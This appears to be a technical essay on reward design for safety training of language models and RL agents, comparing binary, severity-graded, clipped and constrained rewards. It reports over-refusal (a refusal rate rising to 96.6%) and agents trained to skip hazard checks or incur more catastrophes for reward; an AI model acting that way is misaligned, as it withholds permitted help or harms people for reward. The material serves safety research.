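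The method works well when judged by how often answers are unsafe. It raised a four-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 65.7% to 98.9% without making it refuse more harmless requests. The reward floor does little damage in the long run because a chatbot can nearly always refuse. But these tests only count the remaining unsafe answers and don't measure how severe they are.

A binary reward can also make a model refuse too much. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe or controversial one. In the model's non-thinking mode, training with this reward raised the share of safe answers from 64.7% to 100%, according to one outside judge, but it also raised the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%. Before training, the team removed every prompt for which the model's eight answers were all safe or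 all unsafe, because the model can't learn from answers that all get the same score. With a reward graded by severity, it could have learned from the prompts with eight unsafe answers.

The team's second reward normally gives an unsafe answer -10, or the helpfulness model's score if that is lower. A clumsy harmful answer might therefore get a larger penalty than a competent one. Refusals get at most -5, and all other answers get their helpfulness score. With this reward, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. The same judge rated 98.1% of answers safe, while a stricter one rated 86.5% safe.

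Other rewards also distinguish between safe answers but score all unsafe answers the same. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives +2.50 to a safe and friendly answer, +1.25 to one that is only safe and -1 to any unsafe one. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, grades safe answers by helpfulness and gives all unsafe answers the same penalty.

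### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily this could go wrong. They asked o3 twice, in different words, for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. It answered one version in full and refused outright the one that sounded more suspicious.

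Their replacement, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model gives a safety score s between 0 and 1. An answer that fully follows OpenAI's content policy gets 1, a "severe or definitive" violation gets 0, and borderline violations of low severity fall in between. Another reward model gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by declining and offering useful alternatives. The final reward is

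r = h × s.

The table works through some cases with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with a borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Refusal with modestly useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Detailed, with a severe violation | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed, with a far worse violation | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe but useless | 0 | 1 | 0 |

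Near the boundary, training now rewards the model for being more cautious. If the model removes some risky detail and raises s from 0.3 to 0.5 without becoming less helpful, its reward rises from 0.27 to 0.45. A binary reward that counted both versions as unsafe would give them the same score.

But the grading covers only the mild end of the scale. In the four-outcome example, a minor failure might get 0.45, while the serious harm and the catastrophe would both get 0. A minor but clear-cut violation can also get 0, so the score depends partly on how obvious the violation is.

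The reward also encourages some gambles. Suppose a detailed answer is equally likely to count as perfectly safe or as a severe violation. It earns 0.45 on average, more than the certain 0.40 for the refusal. With these numbers, the gamble earns more on average unless the chance of a severe violation is above about 56%, however severe the violation would be.

A more useful refusal makes the gamble less attractive. If the refusal's helpfulness rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the highest acceptable risk drops to about 11%. Rewarding good alternatives may therefore prevent more severe violations than grading violations by severity does. The agents with limited budgets also needed a better alternative rather than a larger penalty.

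### Milder failures

To compare refusal training with safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with each method, and kept the rest of the training the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, although these models differ in many other ways.

Each model answered about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times each. A reasoning model then judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. It also rated the severity of the harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. It was not given the policy for this second rating.

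In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear and left safety about the same for plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of request, by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10 on malicious ones. In both comparisons, the remaining unsafe answers were milder.

OpenAI published the clearest severity figures, which cover 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of which only looked dangerous. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

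GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers to these prompts than o3 did, so moderate- and high-harm answers must have fallen by at least 65% as a share of all its answers. A drop in their share of unsafe answers alone would not show this, because adding many mild violations to the same number of severe ones would also lower that share.

Human reviewers saw a similar change when they compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal or harmful activities. They did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model wrote each answer.

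| Measure | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Change in answers rated clearly unsafe | – | 33% fewer | – | 50% fewer |

In the controlled pair, the share of answers on the unsafe half of the scale fell by about a quarter, from 13% to 10%, while the share with the worst rating, clearly unsafe, fell by a third. These are shares of all answers, so an increase in mild violations cannot explain the drop in clearly unsafe ones.

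One exception was that when malicious users asked for help with illegal activities, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair broke the policy slightly more often than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the extra violations were probably mild. The reward allows for mild violations because a borderline answer can score higher than a safe refusal.

### How much did the grading contribute?

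The controlled comparison tests the whole safe-completion recipe, which has several parts that could make failures milder. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained the model on example answers that taught it to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. The reward for helpfulness was also new. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activities, too, to allow general information that does not make harm materially easier.

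A model that has learned to give an overview instead of step-by-step instructions will tend to make milder mistakes even if every violation scores 0. OpenAI's post about the research, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, similarly says that giving up the choice between complying and refusing makes models more cautious even when they comply.

OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the grading by training a third version with the same recipe but with s rounded to 0 or 1, but Yuan and colleagues report no such version. The biology results are especially hard to attribute to the grading, because a highly harmful answer would usually count as a severe violation and get 0 under either reward. The model may have learned to leave dangerous detail out of borderline cases and then done the same in worse ones, but the experiment can't confirm that.

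A language model made most of the severity ratings, and such models are only moderately good at ranking harm. The human ratings support the overall trend, but their lowest level covers all clearly unsafe answers, so they don't show whether the worst ones became rarer.

OpenAI still evaluates its models on safe completion. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on it, which now also covers models acting as agents, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, has one too. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, and that the improvement extends to high-severity situations. Astra differs from Sol in much more than its safety reward, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of grading by severity either.

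### Other ways to grade a violation

A reward can grade violations on several levels without measuring how harmful they are. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) scores answers from 1 to 5 by how completely they carry out a harmful request. A vague answer gets 3 and a complete one gets 5. This gives the model a reason to stop short of full instructions, but a requested slur and working malware can both get a 5.

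*RefineDrive* (2026) grades unsafe driving in simulation. An unsafe drive scores between 0 and 1, with more points for wider safety margins and later violations, and a safe drive scores between 2 and 2.75. An unsafe drive therefore never scores above a safe one, but different violations can still get different scores. Timing is only a rough guide to harm, so a car that hits a pedestrian late in the drive could score higher than one that scrapes a barrier at the start.

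### The nearest direct tests

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) changed only the form of the reward. They used Jev, a commercial safety judge that estimates the probability p that an answer helps cause harm. One reward was 1 − p, and the other was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model twice with each reward, using GRPO and groups of eight answers.

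With the binary reward, all eight answers got the same score in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, so those groups provided no signal. With the probability reward, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups. On HarmBench, a standard test of whether models carry out harmful requests, the untrained model complied 28.7% of the time. After training, the compliance rates for the two runs were 4.0% and 15.3% with the probability reward, and 16.3% and 16.7% with the binary reward.

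Lee and colleagues also measured the share of all answers to harmful prompts that Jev confidently rated safe but a second judge rated unsafe. With the binary reward, this share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. In the main run with the probability reward, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. On HarmBench alone, the binary reward would have looked like a clear improvement over no training.

However, the second judge often raised false alarms. People checked a sample of disputed answers from runs with the probability reward and found only 13.3% harmful. The increase under the binary reward was statistically significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, and a third judge found no significant change for those prompts.

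More importantly, p measures how sure the judge is that an answer is harmful, not how much harm the answer could do. If Jev is 99% sure that an answer is mildly harmful, the reward is 0.01. If it is 60% sure that another answer would help someone cause a catastrophe, the reward is 0.40. The experiment therefore supports finer scores, but it did not test whether they should reflect severity. Lee and colleagues did not try rewards with three or five levels.

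*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies harms closer to the severe end of the scale. It trained agents on 1,295 simulated business tasks, each of which had a hidden hazard in some attempts (about 12% on average). Acting immediately usually works, but is likely to cause irreversible damage when the hazard is present. The agent can check first, which has a small downside, as in the earlier safety-check example. The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hazard was present.

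| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, penalties × 4 | GRPO, penalties × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 95.9% |

GRPO trained the agents to skip the check, and even penalties eight times as large left all three more harmful than before training. Where larger penalties reduced harm, the agents still did not check more often. Dong and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the group's spread, the same problem as in the safety-check example. Their method, which gives the worst attempts in a group extra weight, made all three models less harmful than before training.

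This experiment multiplied every negative reward by the same number, so it did not grade harms by severity. But it does show that much larger penalties can have little effect on behaviour. A severity-graded reward combined with standard GRPO could fail in the same way.

Neither study trains two models that differ only in whether severe violations all get the same score or are scored by severity, and then counts the worst outcomes from each. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic and grading by severity halves that rate, such a test would need about 240,000 answers from each model for the difference to reach twice its standard error. OpenAI's main test collected about 36,000 answers per model, which would include three or four catastrophic ones at a rate of one in 10,000.

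## How can training keep severe outcomes distinct without becoming unstable?

Removing all clipping from a training system restores the full difference between a minor failure and a catastrophe, but it also brings back the unstable updates that engineers added clipping to prevent. Researchers have tried four ways to avoid this tradeoff. They calculate how large a penalty needs to be, compress large values with a curve that preserves their order, put harm into a separate signal with its own limit, or train on the worst outcomes instead of the average. All four still depend on the agent encountering catastrophes often enough to learn from them.

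### A large enough penalty

An agent might be in a corridor, ten steps from the exit and next to a pit of lava, losing 1 point per step. If falling into the lava ends the task with a 5-point penalty, the best policy is to jump in at once. The agent has a reason to walk to the exit only if the penalty for falling in is more than 10 points.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, tried a range of penalties in a toy problem called the chain-walk. Penalties that were too small could leave the optimal policy unsafe, and very large ones made learning take longer. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe whatever the task's other rewards are. "Safe" here means that no other policy has a lower chance of ending in an unsafe state. Any penalty harsher than the following value is enough:

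min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards for a step. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps that a policy sure to finish the task can take. The controllability C is the smallest non-zero amount by which the choice of policy can change the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

The formula covers the worst case, in which a reckless policy earns R_max on each of D steps before it ends badly, while a safe one earns R_min on each. The reckless policy is then ahead by (R_max − R_min) × D. If recklessness raises the probability of a bad end by only C, it raises the expected penalty by only C times the full penalty, so the full penalty has to be 1/C times that lead to offset it.

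For rewards between -1 and 1, with D = 100 and C = 1, the formula gives a penalty of -200. Clipping rewards at -10 would reduce that penalty to -10.

The formula can also give a much harsher penalty than a task needs. In the earlier safety-check example, the agent makes one decision, and the check changes the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. With a D of 1 and a C of 0.01, the formula again gives -200. But the check lowers the reward by only 0.05, so any penalty harsher than -4 would make the check worthwhile.

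An early version of the theorem treated the formula as the exact threshold, so that any milder penalty would make the optimal policy unsafe. In the 2024 version, D and C give only a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also prove that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it for every environment.

The latest version of the method, in Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, sets the penalty without estimating D or C. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any situation and uses the lowest minus the highest as the penalty. If its estimates run from -100 to +100, the penalty is -200, as in the example above. This leaves nothing to tune, but the penalty depends on the quality of the estimates. An agent whose initial estimates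 are all near zero could begin with almost no penalty.

The researchers tested the approach in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. Their agents reached unsafe states less often than agents trained with several other safety methods, but they also earned lower task rewards and took very cautious routes.

The guarantee treats all unsafe states alike. The researchers acknowledge that breaking a vase is less bad than hitting a baby, and suggest smaller penalties for milder harms. A designer could, for example, give the catastrophe the full -200 and the serious harm -20. But the guarantee would then cover only the catastrophe, and the agent might cause the serious harm whenever that earned more reward. Driving research often uses a single penalty too. *AD4RL* (2024), a set of driving benchmarks, gives -1 for any accident, whether the car hits another vehicle or tries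 to move into a lane that doesn't exist.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a different bound, for tasks in which disaster follows soon after the mistake that causes it. A car that is too fast and too close to a pedestrian hasn't hit anyone yet, but braking no longer helps. They assume that every hopeless situation of this kind leads to an actual violation within H steps. In their model, the agent then stays in the unsafe state and pays C at every later step. If a safe action is available, an optimal policy takes one as long as

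C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between -1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an H of 10, the penalty C has to be above about 1.21. It can be this small only because the agent receives it at every step forever, for a discounted total of about 121 points. Clipping rewards at -10 would leave each penalty intact, but clipping at -1 would reduce it below the bound.

The algorithm also learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It trains the agent on imagined sequences of up to ten steps and applies the penalty to those as well, so the agent can learn about some falls without falling. On four simulated robots, with five runs each, it earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several other safety methods, with far fewer violations. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed the robots' progress on the task.

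The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness, that the range of predictions always includes what really happens, and that the agent plans for the worst prediction in that range. In the experiments, Thomas and colleagues had the agent plan for the average prediction instead, because planning for the worst one made it too cautious to explore.

### Curves that keep outcomes in order

The symlog curve turns the rewards for the three failures into -0.69, -2.40 and -6.91, which are distinct but small enough for stable updates. (The log-sigmoid, used on reward-model scores, also keeps low scores in order.) But using the compressed numbers as rewards changes the agent's goal.

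Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a minor way, while another succeeds 99% of the time and otherwise causes a catastrophe. With symlog rewards, they average 0.55 and 0.62, so training favours the second. With the original rewards, they average 0.80 and -9.01. To avoid a 10% risk of minor failure, an agent with symlog rewards would accept up to a 1.8% risk of catastrophe, about 90 times what the original rewards would justify.

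Compression doesn't have to change the goal if it happens only inside the critic and the code reverses it before the policy uses the critic's predictions. DreamerV3, from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, does this. Pop-Art reverses its own rescaling in the same way.

Converting back gives the wrong answer if outcomes are random and the critic is trained in the simplest way, by minimising squared error, because it then learns to predict the average of the symlog values. For the policy with a 1% risk of catastrophe, this average is 0.62, which converts back to a return of +0.85. The true average return is -9.01. The policy with minor failures gets a prediction of +0.74, so this critic still ranks the riskier policy higher. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) reports robust learning across rewards of different sizes, but it trains its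 critic with this kind of squared error, so the critic would underestimate a rare, enormous loss.

DreamerV3 avoids the error with two-hot encoding. Its critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, which lie close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. With 255 values spaced evenly in symlog terms from -20 to 20, a return of -1000 falls between two values, at about -1021 and -872. The training target puts 86% of the weight on -1021 and 14% on -872, which averages to exactly -1000 before rounding. The critic's prediction is the weighted average of all the values on the original scale, so a well-trained critic predicts -9.01 for the policy with a 1% risk of catastrophe.

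If the critic predicts a probability for each possible return, its updates stay small because the loss depends on the probabilities and not on the values of the returns. A catastrophe with a return of -1000 therefore causes no larger an update than a return of -1 would. But an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the catastrophe's probability still shifts the critic's predicted average return by about 1 point, which is half the difference between a success and a minor failure.

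The policy's updates lack this protection. When only 1% of attempts end in catastrophe, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns are both +1, so DreamerV3 doesn't scale the returns down, and the catastrophe has an advantage of about -991. This preserves the catastrophe's full severity in the policy update but risks making the update unstable.

The evidence for these methods comes from ordinary benchmarks. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and Hafner and colleagues tested removing one technique at a time on 14 of them. Every technique helped on average, and dividing the returns and using two-hot encoding were among the most useful. These tests measured overall scores, not how the agents handled rare disasters.

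Sullivan and colleagues added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO and tested them on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. On the games, the techniques made little difference when rewards were clipped. Without clipping, the techniques recovered most of the performance that PPO otherwise loses, though clipping alone still did slightly better. Symlog contributed by far the most. On the control tasks, where rewards already had a sensible scale, the techniques made results slightly worse.

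Two-hot encoding generally hurt PPO, even in combination with the other techniques, although it lets DreamerV3 predict averages correctly. The PPO version seems to average on the compressed scale before converting back, which would leave the averages wrong. If so, the experiments did not test the version that would matter most for rare catastrophes.

Compression also makes large returns harder to tell apart. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a logarithm shrinks the difference between returns of 19 and 20 to 0.05. Symlog shrinks the difference between -990 and -1000 to 0.01, although the original gap of 10 is as large as the penalty for a serious harm. The paper's alternative uses a logarithm for small returns and a straight line for larger ones, which preserves those differences but also brings back the large numbers.

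### A separate limit on harm

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent two signals, a reward for the task and a cost for harm. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost below a limit d. A common way to do this is to maximise

E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − d),

where E stands for the average and λ is the price of harm. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer chooses an acceptable amount of harm, and training finds the penalty that achieves it. Large costs also can't distort the scale of the task reward, which is part of the appeal of normalising several rewards separately.

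Safe RLHF applies this idea to language models. One model scores how helpful an answer is, another scores how harmful it is, and training raises helpfulness while holding the average harm score below a limit. But harmless answers get negative harm scores, so they can offset a very harmful answer in the average. For example, ninety-nine answers that score -1 would offset one that scores +99.

A yes-or-no cost can also give bad and catastrophic outcomes the same score. If serious harms and catastrophes both have a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost per attempt is 0.01, an agent can cause one or the other in up to 1% of attempts. It would replace all its serious harms with catastrophes if that raised its reward even slightly. The task reward won't prevent this unless it accounts for severity.

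A graded cost keeps severe outcomes distinct by assigning higher costs to worse harms. If a serious harm has a cost of 10 and a catastrophe 1,000, a limit of 0.1 on the average cost per attempt allows a serious harm in 1% of attempts or a catastrophe in 0.01%. A designer can also set a separate limit for each level of harm, so the agent can't make up for more catastrophes by causing fewer serious harms. But a graded cost brings back the large numbers that can make training unstable, and a separate limit on catastrophes requires the training code to estimate how often a very rare event happens.

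The methods work worst when the limit is zero, which is what most people would choose for a catastrophe. The average cost can't go below zero, so λ rises after every violation and never comes down. *SB-TRPO* (2025) finds that existing methods, designed for limits that allow some violations, either break a strict limit or obey it but perform the task very poorly. Safety Gym experiments often use a limit of 25, according to Nangue Tasse and colleagues, so success on them doesn't mean an agent avoids hazards completely.

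Training can also go wrong early, before the policy has learned which actions break the limit. *SafeMPO* (Mattick et al., 2026) addresses this by first calculating an improved policy that is closer to obeying the limit, then training the network to copy it. Even the simplest version did at least as well as carefully tuned alternatives. The method makes learning to obey a limit more stable, but the designer still has to define a cost that reflects severity.

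### Training on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst few percent of outcomes. An agent trained to maximize the average of its worst 5% of outcomes gives no weight to the other 95%. The table compares the two policies from the symlog example under several measures.

| Measure | 10% minor failures | 1% catastrophes | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average original reward | 0.80 | -9.01 | Minor failures |
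| Average clipped reward | 0.80 | 0.98 | Catastrophes |
| Average symlog reward | 0.55 | 0.62 | Catastrophes |
| Share of attempts that fail | 10% | 1% | Catastrophes |
| Worst 5%, original rewards | -1 | -199.2 | Minor failures |
| Worst 5%, clipped rewards | -1 | +0.6 | Catastrophes |

CVaR can distinguish catastrophes from minor failures only if it uses the original rewards. If the code clips them first, the worst 5% of one policy's outcomes are all minor failures at -1, while the worst 5% of the other's are one-fifth catastrophes at -1 and four-fifths successes at +1. CVaR then favours the policy that causes catastrophes by a wider margin than the ordinary average does.

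With the original rewards, the ordinary average already leads to the right choice here. CVaR adds caution, which can help when a designer has underestimated how bad a catastrophe is. But it can also give the same score to policies with very different catastrophe rates. The average of a policy's worst 5% of outcomes is -1000 whether catastrophes make up 5% of all its outcomes or half of them. An agent that starts out causing many catastrophes would therefore gain nothing from causing somewhat fewer. A designer can avoid this by averaging over a larger share of the worst outcomes at first and shrinking that share as the agent improves.

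Another kind of risk measure uses every outcome but gives bad ones more weight:

(1/β) ln E[exp(β × return)]

A negative β makes the agent cautious. With β at -1, a 1% chance of catastrophe gives a score of about -995, nearly the same as a certain catastrophe. With β at -0.001, the score is about -16, compared with an ordinary average of -9. The right β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

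The calculation can also fail. With β at -1, the catastrophe's term is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) rewrites the formula because calculating it directly is unstable. The paper's experiments ruled out one variant in which the agent learned not to move and earned nothing. This happened for every negative β and also when β was close to zero, where the measure is nearly the ordinary average, so too much caution can't fully explain it.

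Dong and colleagues applied a related idea to simulated business tasks. Their method gives extra weight to the worst attempts in a group, and it reduced harm. But hazards appeared in about 12% of attempts at those tasks. If only one attempt in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, the worst 5% of a typical batch contains only ordinary failures.

### Catastrophes are missing from the data

If an agent causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 attempts will include none. It takes about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Until one occurs, a penalty of -1000 has no effect on training, a critic has no large loss to predict, and the weight a constrained method puts on harm stays flat or falls.

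Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, calculate how large the accident penalty must be for a car that is learning to overtake. A drive without an accident earns between -1 and 1, and an accident brings a penalty of r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average reward by p × r. When p × r is small, the car may earn more reward by driving recklessly and overtaking more often. To keep the probability of an accident down to p, the designer therefore needs a penalty much larger than 1/p.

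But the variance of the reward then grows roughly as p × r², where p is the probability of an accident and r is the size of the penalty. Suppose the aim is at most one accident in a million drives, and the penalty is ten million. At that accident rate, the standard deviation is about 10,000, while the rewards for ordinary drives differ by at most 2. Even the average over 100 million drives would have a standard error of about 1. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help much, because training has to estimate the baseline from the same noisy data.

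Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the strictest safety rules belong outside the learning process. In their design, a learned policy chooses what to aim for, such as a speed, a lane position and which cars to let through. A planner that doesn't learn then picks a path, rejecting any that would leave the road or come too close to another car. They tested this on a difficult merge in heavy traffic using private software and data, and they present the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. A planner like this can rule out only the dangers its designers have described.

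### Learning to recognise danger

An agent can also forget the catastrophes it has seen. As it gets better at avoiding them, they make up a smaller share of its recent experience, and further training can overwrite what it learned about them. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues showed this in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), using a simple game in which a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A standard DQN quickly learned to turn back near the top. With more training, it kept switching between this policy and one that always walked off the edge, and its rate of falls never dropped to zero.

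Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability F of a catastrophe within the next few steps. When a catastrophe happens, the code stores the situations that led up to it in a list of dangerous ones. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations, so examples of danger remain half of its data however rare catastrophes become. Training then lowers the value of the next situation by

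λ × F,

where λ is a constant that the designer chooses. On the hill, λ was 40, so a 25% chance of falling cost 10 points. The agent gets this warning every time it approaches the edge, even if it turns back in time. If the warnings are accurate and the best policy never goes near danger, Lipton and colleagues prove that the warnings leave the best policy unchanged.

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear eventually stopped falling. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a standard DQN typically dropped the pole or left the screen 4,000 to 5,000 times. Some agents with intrinsic fear did so only a few hundred times, but others did much worse because the second network predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer recover. Marking the last 20 moves as dangerous gave earlier and more gradual warnings.

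The results on Atari games were less clear. The researchers counted each lost life as a catastrophe, and intrinsic fear raised scores in all three games they tried. In Seaquest, though, the agent trained with it eventually lost lives about as often as the standard agent, apparently incurring more catastrophes to score more points.

The method needs a detector that recognises a catastrophe after it has happened, and the agent has to cause some catastrophes before it can learn the warning signs. F can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed λ. A 90% chance of a serious harm therefore gets a larger penalty than a 10% chance of a catastrophe. A designer could train a separate warning network for each level of harm and give each its own λ. Lipton and colleagues also expect the method to fail if a single action can cause a catastrophe from any situation, because there would be no warning signs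 to learn.

### Predicted and simulated disasters

The more recent *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses models that interpret both images and text to give a driving agent a score between 0 and 1 at each moment. The score is designed to help the agent anticipate risks before a crash. If the agent does crash, it receives a large fixed penalty instead. The agent still learned to drive safely when the researchers set this penalty to zero, although it still lost all later rewards after a crash. Early warnings can evidently replace much of a large penalty's effect. However, they don't necessarily reflect severity, and the crash penalty is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting an obstacle.

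An agent can experience disasters in a simulator without hurting anyone, but a policy that is safe there may not be safe in the real world. *SPiDR*, a method presented at NeurIPS 2025, trains the agent in many randomly altered versions of a simulator. Its limit on harm accounts for uncertainty about the real world, so the agent has to leave a margin for the simulator's errors.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy derived from recorded data or a simulator. The agent explores using a model that predicts the effects of its actions and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. When the pessimistic prediction looks unsafe, the cautious policy takes over. The researchers prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning if their assumptions hold. This method removes the need to learn from real catastrophes, but it requires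 a cautious policy that is reliable from the start.

Agents can also learn from recorded data alone. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy this way under a limit on total cost. The agent causes no harm while it learns because it makes no new attempts, but the records may contain few catastrophes or none.

A simulator can show the agent rare hazards far more often than they really occur, which also helps stability. Suppose a child runs into the road in one drive out of 10,000, and hitting the child scores -1000. If the simulator includes the child in one drive out of ten, training has to multiply the rewards from those drives by 0.001 to keep the average correct. Each collision then counts as -1 instead of -1000, so clipping the weighted rewards at -1 would not change it. For an agent that always hits the child,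 collisions lower the average reward by 0.1 either way, but their contribution to the variance falls from about 100 to about 0.1.

The training signal still reflects the collision's severity, but through many small penalties instead of one large one. The multiplier has to be right. If the child actually appears in one drive out of 1,000, training gives the collision a tenth of the weight it should have. If nobody put the child in the simulator, the collision gets no weight.

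## When is a limit on negative reward a good idea?

A floor does no harm when the detail it removes would not have changed what the agent should do. Engineers have found cases like this, and some philosophers and AI safety writers see advantages in a floor even when the lost detail matters. Their arguments support floors at different levels, and most give little support to a floor as high as -1 in the four-outcome example.

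### A cap that rescued training

Rewards for robots often include a penalty for speed, to encourage smooth braking. The penalty usually grows with the square of the speed, so a robot that flails about early in training can run up enormous losses. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, tested a cap on this penalty:

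r = r₀(position) − β × min(speed², 4)

The term r₀ rewards being close to the target, and β is the weight of the speed penalty. The penalty stops growing once the squared speed reaches 4. The experiments used PPO to train two simulated machines. Pendubot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing up and balance, and Franka is a seven-joint arm that has to reach a posture and hold it. Each row of the table shows one training run, with β = 1 wherever there is a penalty.

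| Machine and speed penalty | Time held at target | Size of the lowest return target | Critic's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot, none | 6.87 s | 910 | 320 |
| Pendubot, uncapped | 0.018 s | 3,010,000 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot, capped | 5.72 s | 1,150 | 1,040 |
| Franka, none | 14.58 s | 69 | 0.5 |
| Franka, uncapped | 0.008 s | 1,910 | 1,090 |
| Franka, capped | 9.46 s | 187 | 149 |

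A few very fast samples dominated the critic's training until the cap reduced their influence. In a larger comparison with five runs per setting, the cap again restored much of the lost performance.

The cap worked because the task didn't need the detail it removed. A robot that rushes past the target earns less while it is away from it, so the position reward already trains it to brake. Zhang and colleagues trained robots on seven tasks with no speed penalty, and 87% to 100% of attempts succeeded, even though success required a low speed. In the table, both machines did better with no penalty than with a capped one.

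Speed did matter in a version of the Franka task that rewarded only the position and orientation of the arm's hand. The joints can keep moving while the hand stays still, and the reward is then the same as if the whole arm had stopped. Without a speed penalty, the arm met the speed requirement only 8.8% of the time, compared with 75.9% when the reward covered every joint. Adding an uncapped penalty with a weight of 0.001 raised the rate from 8.8% to 77.5%. The small weight kept the information about speed and avoided the extreme losses.

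These simulated arms also can't hurt anyone. If a fast arm could hit a person, it would do far more harm at a squared speed of 500 than at 5, but a cap at 4 would give both the same penalty, however much it helped the critic.

### When scores are more precise than the truth

A floor can also remove score differences that don't reflect differences in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues found that correct answers about Wimbledon received widely different scores. They judge a reward model by its discriminative ability and its specificity. Discriminative ability is how often the better of two answers scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance. Specificity is how often two equally good answers score within that tolerance of each other.

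In their simplest model, true quality comes in levels one unit apart, and the reward model adds an error anywhere between -½ and +½. For a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and answers one level apart, this gives

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε).

The average of the two measures is at most 5/6, when ε is 2/3. If a designer instead divides the scores into levels at the right places, both measures are perfect.

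In practice, nobody knows where the right places are. The researchers' method, reward clustering, estimates them from the reward model's own uncertainty. It scores each answer four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units, and uses the variation as a standard deviation. If two answers' scores differ by d and have a combined standard deviation of s, the probability that the real gap is smaller than Δ is

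Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method puts answers in the same cluster if this probability is high enough for every pair. It then ranks the clusters and uses the ranks as rewards.

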